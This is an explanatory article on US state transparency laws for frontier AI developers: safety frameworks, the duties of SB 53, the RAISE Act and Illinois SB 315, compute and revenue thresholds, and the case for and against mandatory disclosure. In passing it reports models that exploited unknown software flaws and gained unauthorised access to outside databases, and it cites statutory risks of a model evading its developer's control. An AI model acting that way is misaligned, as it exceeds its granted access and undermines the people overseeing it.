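# Transparency requirements for frontier AI safety frameworks, and how they differ from broader AI regulation

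## What a safety framework is and how publishing one became a legal duty

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in those models and what it will do to limit them. Companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in 2023. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. These are usually called transparency laws, which distinguishes them from regulation in which the state decides how safe a model has to be. They require somewhat more than transparency, and much of the dispute about them concerns how far beyond disclosure such laws should go.

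### Frontier models and the harms the laws address

"Frontier model" is ordinarily a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, but the three states define it by the amount of computation used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is one that has learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The total number of operations includes any further training that the developer later adds to an existing model. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. All three states reserve the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

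Safety frameworks address rare but very large harms. SB 53 sets two conditions for a catastrophic risk. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Second, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A risk must meet both conditions, although some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, list the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives.

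The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government and a model's repetition of information already available in much the same form from other sources. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Most everyday complaints about AI therefore fall outside these laws. The laws don't cover a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants, or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time, since no single incident comes near the threshold. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word. The European Union's rules also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs through June 2026.

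### How a framework works

In California's statute, a framework consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Under such a framework, the developer first names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold for each, the level of ability at which the danger would become severe. It tests its models before release, and often during training, to see how close they are to these thresholds. It also states in advance what it will do when a model reaches one, which is usually to add safeguards against misuse and guard the model's weights more closely. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals them has the model. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer may have to withhold the model.

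The earliest example was the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, published in September 2023, defined a series of capability levels and paired each with the mitigations it would require. In the October 2024 version, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it required stricter protections against both theft of its weights and misuse by customers.

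Setting thresholds early helps because a company that waits until a model is finished will be weighing the danger against a launch date and a large sum already spent. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and can choose vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks against risk-management criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

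Developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes heavily. Anthropic reached its third major version in 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. Some revisions are trivial. In April 2026, Anthropic logged two small wording changes after readers pointed out unclear passages. Other revisions change what the company has promised. GovAI wrote of the third version that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company will not keep in practice, though it left open whether the change would be a net gain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that when companies publish no log of changes and give no reasons for them, it can be hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a weakening of commitments. It also identifies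 revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific.

### From company policy to statute

By GovAI's count, eleven other companies have published frameworks since Anthropic did. Much of the pressure to do so came from governments. On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government stressed that they also included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

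Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is quite demanding on paper. Companies were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how they had arrived at them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. If no mitigation could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the companies promised not to develop or deploy it. But the commitments carried no penalty, and they allowed each company's approach to "evolve", provided that it gave its reasons in public.

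By 2025, developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and the open question was whether to leave the practice voluntary. California's legislators decided against that in SB 53. They wrote in its opening findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting in a way that was consistent and sufficient to protect the public. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word. California had earlier tried a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 was closer to what the companies were already doing.

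| Law | Signed | In force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Much the same duties, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The same duties again, plus a yearly independent audit |

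New York's law has two signing dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the amendments brought it more in line with California's law. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will be in force from 2027, so descriptions of the bill written in 2025 can be misleading. Illinois followed the same model and was the first state to add a compulsory audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

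CSIS compared six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks found, and publication of the framework. According to CSIS, the states' more ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That may reflect a sensible consensus. It also means that the regulated firms supplied much of the template, and that how demanding the resulting law is depends heavily on what those firms write in their frameworks.

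### Four kinds of duty

Laws on frontier AI use similar names for quite different duties. The duties are easier to compare when sorted by how much the state decides instead of the developer, from least to most.

1. Disclose your plan. The developer must publish its framework, and the state takes no view on whether the plan is any good. Duties to publish information about a new model, or to report an incident to an agency, belong here too.
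2. Follow the plan you disclosed. The developer still writes the rules, but breaking them becomes a violation of law.
3. Let an outsider check. An independent auditor examines whether the developer has done what it said it would. From 2028 large developers must hire one every year under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. In California and New York a developer need only describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved.
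4. Meet a standard the state sets. Here the government decides what is safe enough, or which measures a developer must take. The RAISE bill as first passed was of this kind in one respect: it would have prohibited the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", the Future of Privacy Forum noted while the bill was awaiting signature. The amended law has no such prohibition.

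Disclosure is a transparency duty in the strict sense because it requires developers to reveal practices, risks or events without setting a government standard for the model's safety. A state standard is the clearest example of a prescriptive duty. An audit is harder to classify because the state requires it, but in Illinois the auditor checks the developer largely against the developer's own document.

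"Transparency law", as people use the phrase, normally covers both disclosing a plan and following it. The central sentence of SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Failing to comply with one's own framework is a separate violation from failing to publish or failing to report, and each carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The New York and Illinois laws use the same four verbs and also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework.

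Readers who rely on summaries of SB 53 may not know that the law requires developers to comply with their frameworks. The official digest at the head of the bill includes the words "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" but leaves out "comply with". The Future of Privacy Forum's list of the law's four major obligations includes the duty to publish a framework but not the duty to obey it.

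Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will test every new model for the ability to assist with biological weapons, then releases one untested because the testing team was busy. If the law only required developers to publish a framework, this developer would have complied. It might be liable for a misleading statement, which SB 53 also forbids, but that rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption in its text, so skipping the test would itself be a violation.

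How much this adds depends on what the developer wrote down. It is easy to hold a company to a promise to run a named test before each release, but probably harder to hold it to a promise to act on risks it considers "severe", and the 2025 scores suggest that much of the existing language is closer to the second kind. The states also did not adopt the strongest of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to deploy a model whose risks cannot be brought below the threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides on deployment, but leaves the decision to the developer. A company that puts the Seoul promise into its own framework is bound by it in California as long as the promise stays there, and the company may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

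A few provisions in these laws do prescribe particular measures. Under SB 53, a large developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence in form, but the items the statute lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The other condition is that the developer pay a share of the regulator's costs.

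## Why mandatory disclosure is seen as a small burden

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern the most powerful AI models. In June 2025, their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Developers would use their own expertise to manage risks, publish information about how they do so, and face independent checks on their claims. The academics endorsed no particular bill, but Encode (2025), an advocacy group that supported SB 53, called the report the bill's foundation.

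A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and summarise their test results whenever they release a model. It suggested example thresholds of $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. California's SB 53 set its revenue threshold five times higher. Anthropic's proposal would have made it illegal for developers to lie about following their frameworks, and SB 53 went further by also penalising them for failing to follow them.

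Supporters of mandatory disclosure laws claim that disclosure does some good and burdens companies little. They offer several largely independent arguments, some stronger than others.

### Developers know more than regulators

Developers see their models' test results and security arrangements before anyone outside does. A regulator would need this information from them before writing detailed safety rules, and a disclosure law starts by requiring it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how California should carry out SB 53, starts from the same premise, that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and show the evidence behind it.

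Two of the historical cases in the California Report concern tobacco and oil companies that withheld what they knew about the harms of their products. By the 1950s outside researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of what they knew came out only through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. A 1968 study for an oil industry trade association linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

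These cases show why the public needs inside information, but they give weaker support to a law under which the company writes its own disclosures. A tobacco company in 1960 could have published a framework for managing health risks and left out its laboratory results. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. They also doubt that developers fully understand their own models. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to look for flaws, but companies' terms of service often forbid this. The knowledge gap is therefore as good a reason for outside checks as for disclosure, but California required only disclosure.

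### Fixed technical rules go out of date

Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months. John Bailey agrees in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-centre think tank. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

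For example, a safety standard written around the training methods of early 2024 would have needed rewriting a year later. Until the SB 1047 veto, developers had improved their models mainly by using more computation in training. Within months, they were also getting large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answered, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that building a model with a given level of performance now took less computation.

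But the California Report also has examples of prescriptive rules that did not hold an industry back. California's building code requires each stair to be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep, and this has not stopped builders from putting up houses. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968 despite the car industry's opposition. The road safety agency estimates that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making American carmakers less competitive.

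In both of these cases, people knew what worked before the state required it. Nobody yet has a comparable safeguard for an AI system that evades its developer's control, which is a fair reason to hold off on prescribing one, but that reason doesn't apply to every risk. Protecting model weights from theft is mostly a matter of computer security, and Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier work that lists suitable measures, such as access controls and the detection of insider threats. They add that it is unclear whether leading developers use several of these measures. A legislature could require some of them today, before the science of AI settles.

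Disclosure laws also contain a fixed technical rule, the threshold of 10^26 operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a broadly favourable commentary from a libertarian think tank, puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, a model that just reaches the threshold could be matched four years later with an eighth of the computation, well below the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had made the same complaint about SB 1047, that a threshold nobody can update may come to cover routine models and miss smaller, more capable ones.

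### Disclosure produces evidence for later rules

Legislators who regulate AI early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, they may act only after serious harm. Researchers call this the evidence dilemma. A disclosure requirement partly resolves it because it starts producing evidence immediately and lets legislators make the harder decisions later.

Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example of the harm that waiting can do. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. A 1976 article described how hard it was to secure the operating systems of the day. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but nobody rebuilt the architecture, and the network's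 weaknesses were very hard to remove once businesses had moved onto it.

AI developers had room to disclose more when disclosure was mostly voluntary. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 major developers average scores for openness of 47% on risks, 31% on their efforts to reduce those risks, and 15% on their models' effects once in use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53's yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop rather than a single act of compliance.

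The loop works only if companies report what happens. Experience under Europe's incident-reporting duty is not encouraging. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of OpenAI not reporting a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. This may be partly because it is unclear which events the duty covers. Gaps like this can do more harm than an obvious lack of data, because a legislator may take few reports to mean few incidents.

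This argument also works only for so long, because it justifies disclosure as a first step, and a second must eventually follow. Its advocates mostly agree. *Trust but Verify*, published about a year after SB 53 became law, describes models that have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and concludes that governance of advanced AI should not stop at SB 53. Anthropic had offered its 2025 proposal as an interim step, and by June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it was asking for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

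### Leading firms already publish the documents

A company that already tests its models and writes up the results only has to prepare them for publication. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency need not slow innovation because companies already produce much of the information for internal use, and governments can reduce the work further by avoiding duplicate reports. Anthropic made a similar point, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with frameworks like its own. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic praised it for giving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures and for sparing smaller companies.

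This argument calls for some caution because of who makes it. A law requiring a practice is a smaller burden for companies that already follow it than for rivals that don't. The circle of experts is also small. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and *Trust but Verify*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and helped write the second, has since joined Anthropic. None of this makes the argument wrong, but agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it would be if their writers were unconnected.

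The law also changes what companies write in their frameworks. A company could make ambitious commitments in a voluntary framework because breaking them carried little legal risk. Now that a breach can bring a penalty, its lawyers have a reason to remove any promise it might not keep. The public is left with vaguer frameworks, a burden that compliance budgets will not include.

Bommasani and colleagues also strongly believe that AI companies are not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point where any further openness would have to weaken security, expose trade secrets or slow the company down. They do not measure this, but if they are right, companies could disclose some information with almost no downside. The claim seems reasonable for facts that competitors already know or for a general account of how a company tests. It would be false for a specific vulnerability, and Bommasani and colleagues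 would have companies warn those who can fix the flaw before publishing it.

In the United States, a disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to speak. According to the California Report, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than one that is "highly subjective". A list of tests with their results clearly fits the first description, but a company's view of which catastrophic risks it can tolerate may not.

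### A legal duty removes the gain from silence

Suppose two companies each discover that a new model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. One publishes the finding and delays its release to add safeguards. The other keeps quiet, releases on time and wins the customers. If disclosure is voluntary, the first company has lost customers by being honest and will be more reluctant to publish next time. The Federation of American Scientists noted this weakness in a voluntary federal scheme for assessing AI risks, where officially only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow through. A legal duty to disclose puts both companies in the same position. Anthropic stressed that such a duty would also stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as their models become more powerful.

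This is probably the best of the arguments, since it holds even if every leading firm already publishes a framework. Firms that publish now may stop when their findings are more embarrassing and competition is harder. But it is easier to make companies publish something than to make them publish specifics. The second company could describe its pathogen tests too vaguely for anyone to tell what it had found. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to produce a "race to the top" in safety, provided that someone verifies what the companies publish.

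### What compliance costs

Most of the available figures are for costs to the state. Encode told legislators that the state would have to pay for handling incident reports, any later revision of the law's scope, and enforcement, and that penalties would more than cover the enforcement. A fiscal analysis of an earlier version of the bill, written for the California Legislature, put the state Justice Department's costs at about $1.1 million at first and then $2 million a year for eight staff. It also included $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing platform that was part of the bill but is unrelated to disclosure.

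| Measure | Who made the estimate | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department work under an earlier SB 53 | Legislative fiscal analysis | About $1.1 million, then $2 million a year |
| Planning for CalCompute | Government Operations Agency | $2.5 million |
| A commission to oversee frontier AI companies (proposed) | Legislative Analyst's Office | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

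The state would have to win two maximum penalties of $1 million every year to cover $2 million, so Encode's expectation looks optimistic. The estimate may not fit the final law, because the September 2025 amendments send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. It is still useful for scale, since the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the proposed commission to cost perhaps ten times as much or more, with fees and penalties covering most of it.

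None of these figures includes what developers spend, so they don't show whether the burden on companies is small. That claim rests on the argument about existing documents and on the size of the companies. As a hypothetical example, ten full-time specialists at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be minor for the largest developers, though a company close to the threshold would notice it.

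### What disclosure laws did in other fields

Governments have long used disclosure to reduce risk. The Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard, traces the method from the financial reports American companies have had to publish since the 1930s to safety ratings on new cars and nutrition labels on food. Studies of such laws have found some successes, though not always the ones advocates cite.

One successful disclosure rule, from a 1986 law, required American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, but did not limit the releases. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the government first published the figures. *Information as Regulation* (Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell the most later cut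 their emissions more than others in their industries did. But the companies were reporting their own emissions. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, the readings did not always show the large drops that companies had reported.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began having restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. This was a standard example of disclosure preventing harm for years, until Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and found no health effect. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grading started, so admissions also fell afterwards in neighbouring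 counties that had not changed their grading. Ho later served as a senior adviser on the California Report.

Drinking water may be a closer parallel to AI, because customers can rarely change supplier. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. During that period, a new federal rule made the larger systems mail customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead estimate that the rule reduced total violations at those utilities by 30% to 44%, apparently because embarrassment, or the fear of it, was enough to make them improve.

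The best-known sceptics of mandated disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people read it, understand it and act on it. At least one of these steps usually fails, partly because people receive far more disclosures than they could ever read. They say lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws because the laws look like action, cost the government little and offend few people. Evidence on readers supports their argument. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

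Safety frameworks avoid part of this criticism. Hardly any ordinary user of a chatbot will read one, but the law can work without them if researchers, journalists, business customers and state lawyers do. In other ways AI compares badly with the successful cases:

- Factories reported in pounds and restaurants displayed a letter, so anyone could compare them. Each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and describes them in prose.
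- Government inspectors awarded the hygiene grades, and air monitors could expose a false emissions report. An outsider has no comparable way to check most of what a developer writes about its internal tests.
- A diner who avoids a badly graded restaurant protects himself. A business that buys access to an AI model bears almost none of the risk that someone else will use the model to start an epidemic, so it has less reason to switch.
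- Water violations are frequent enough to count before and after a law. Catastrophes, by design of the statute, are very rare, and it could be many years before anyone can tell whether disclosure prevented one.

Scoring by outside reviewers partly provides a common grade for frameworks, but it assesses developers' plans and doesn't show what they do in practice.

### Paperwork, and too little protection

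The Reason Foundation worries that reporting could become a formality. Its main example is that large developers must send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed. These filings could turn into "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them and shares what it learns.

That seems right about the quarterly summaries, whose value depends almost entirely on whether one state office has people who can interpret them. It is less convincing about the frameworks, which are public and have readers, including the researchers who score them and the people who spotted unclear passages in Anthropic's. A legislature that wanted less paperwork could drop the summaries for quarters when nothing has changed and lose very little.

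Other critics think the duties are too light. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough." *Against AI Half Measures*, a law article on an earlier set of federal measures, calls disclosure and similar measures "bare-minimum 'guardrails'". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

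Mandatory disclosure is cheap largely because the state does not judge whether a model is safe, which is also why the law guarantees so little. Low cost alone does not make up for that, but supporters can reply that a cheap law has to achieve very little to be worth having. If compliance cost the whole industry $20 million a year, the law would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody knows whether disclosure lowers the risk even that much, but the reduction needed for the larger disaster is small.

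The same reasoning can justify much more than disclosure. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting duties as an early step that creates no significant barrier to innovation, but it also argues that if transformative AI may come soon, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth doing. Audits or security standards could pass that test too, so the small burden of disclosure is a reason to adopt it but not to stop there. The tobacco case shows the danger of stopping. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line, and weak federal regulation then displaced stronger efforts by the states.

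## Which developers have to disclose

Disclosure laws cost the industry little partly because they apply to very few companies. They cover only companies that train a model with an enormous amount of computation, and most of the duties apply only if the company also has high revenue. California's legislators intended this narrow scope, and their findings, printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

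### Counting training compute

The first test is whether training the model took more than 10^26 operations, often abbreviated to FLOP. Some summaries wrongly give this as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. The law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so they can push a model over the threshold even if the original training run stayed below it.

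A developer can estimate the figure before it starts. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Roughly two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and then only those active parameters count. This gives a simple formula:

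compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and just below California's threshold of 10^26. With 500 billion active parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in California. Further training equal to a little over 4% of the original run would also take the smaller model past California's threshold.

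SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computation on it. A company can therefore become a frontier developer months before it releases anything. A business that downloads somebody else's frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly is probably not one, because it has not itself used close to 10^26 operations. The wording leaves some doubt because the model's total includes the original training run, and Cooley advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

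The statute does not mention the experiments that come before a training run. AI companies spend heavily on these to find better training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and a good method can make the final run smaller. A company might therefore use far more than 10^26 operations on a project and still produce a model below the threshold.

### Revenue and the lighter duties below it

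The $500 million revenue test for large developers uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Google DeepMind's revenue is therefore combined with that of its parent, Alphabet. A start-up in which a large technology company holds a minority stake is judged on its own revenue, unless the stake gives that company control.

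Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028. A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue might never become one, however much it spends on training.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the smaller developers' report as "high-level", with details including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Smaller developers do not have to write a safety framework or summarise their risk assessments. CSIS describes the law as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue test, but this is true only of the heavier duties.

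New York's law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that are doing academic research, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California's law has no academic exemption and no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply outside California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that the narrower scope may help New York's law withstand legal challenges.

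Neither limit currently excludes much. The known models of this size come from companies, and a chatbot that anyone can use online is almost certainly operating in New York. The territorial limit would matter more for a model that a company trains in another state and uses only in its offices there.

### Tests based on spending

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, keeps the threshold of 10^26 but sorts developers mainly by their spending on AI development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists two upper tiers, both of which count spending by a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

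| Law or bill | Training compute | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
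| EU AI Act, top tier | 10^25, or designation by the European AI Office | None |

We can see how much the choice of test matters by varying the developer of the model with 500 billion active parameters. We assume each company's revenue has been steady for three years.

| Yearly revenue | AI development spending over three years | Status in California | Status under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
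| $10 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| $200 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Large |
| $600 million | $400 million | Large | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| $8 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |

The EU would put all four developers in its top tier. Unlike California's law, the federal bill covers the second company, which is plainly a serious AI developer despite its modest sales. The bill still misses the first company, which has spent $3 billion but sold almost nothing, and so fails the $50 million revenue test.

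The top federal tier would not be hard for a leading company to reach. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that went to serving customers, which may not count as development, but the bill counts three years of spending together.

### How many models and companies are covered

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which developers have to disclose. CSIS, relying on the research institute Epoch AI, counted three known models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It counted about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, and concluded that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

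That count is almost certainly too low. A list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 already had 33 models at or above 10^25, eight of them without a numerical estimate. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Epoch AI called the Claude figure speculative and thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. In its own checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be enough to move either model across the threshold.

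The three models in the CSIS count also date from 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 overview page still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, even though training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies have probably trained larger models without disclosing the compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recently put the leading models at roughly 10^27. A speculative forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for what is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. These rough figures suggest that the best models are now at about ten times California's threshold.

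In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection leaves out unannounced models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that treats a substantially modified version as a new release could cover more.

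The number of companies is much smaller, at a rough guess between five and ten with the full set of duties. In its search for large models, Epoch AI named seven developers known to have enough hardware to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Adding Anthropic makes eight, but some of these may not have trained a model above 10^26 operations. From 2027, New York's regulator must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should give a firmer number.

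The cost of these laws depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models, because a company can write one safety framework for all its frontier models. Each model released would still need its own transparency report.

### Whether size is a good proxy for danger

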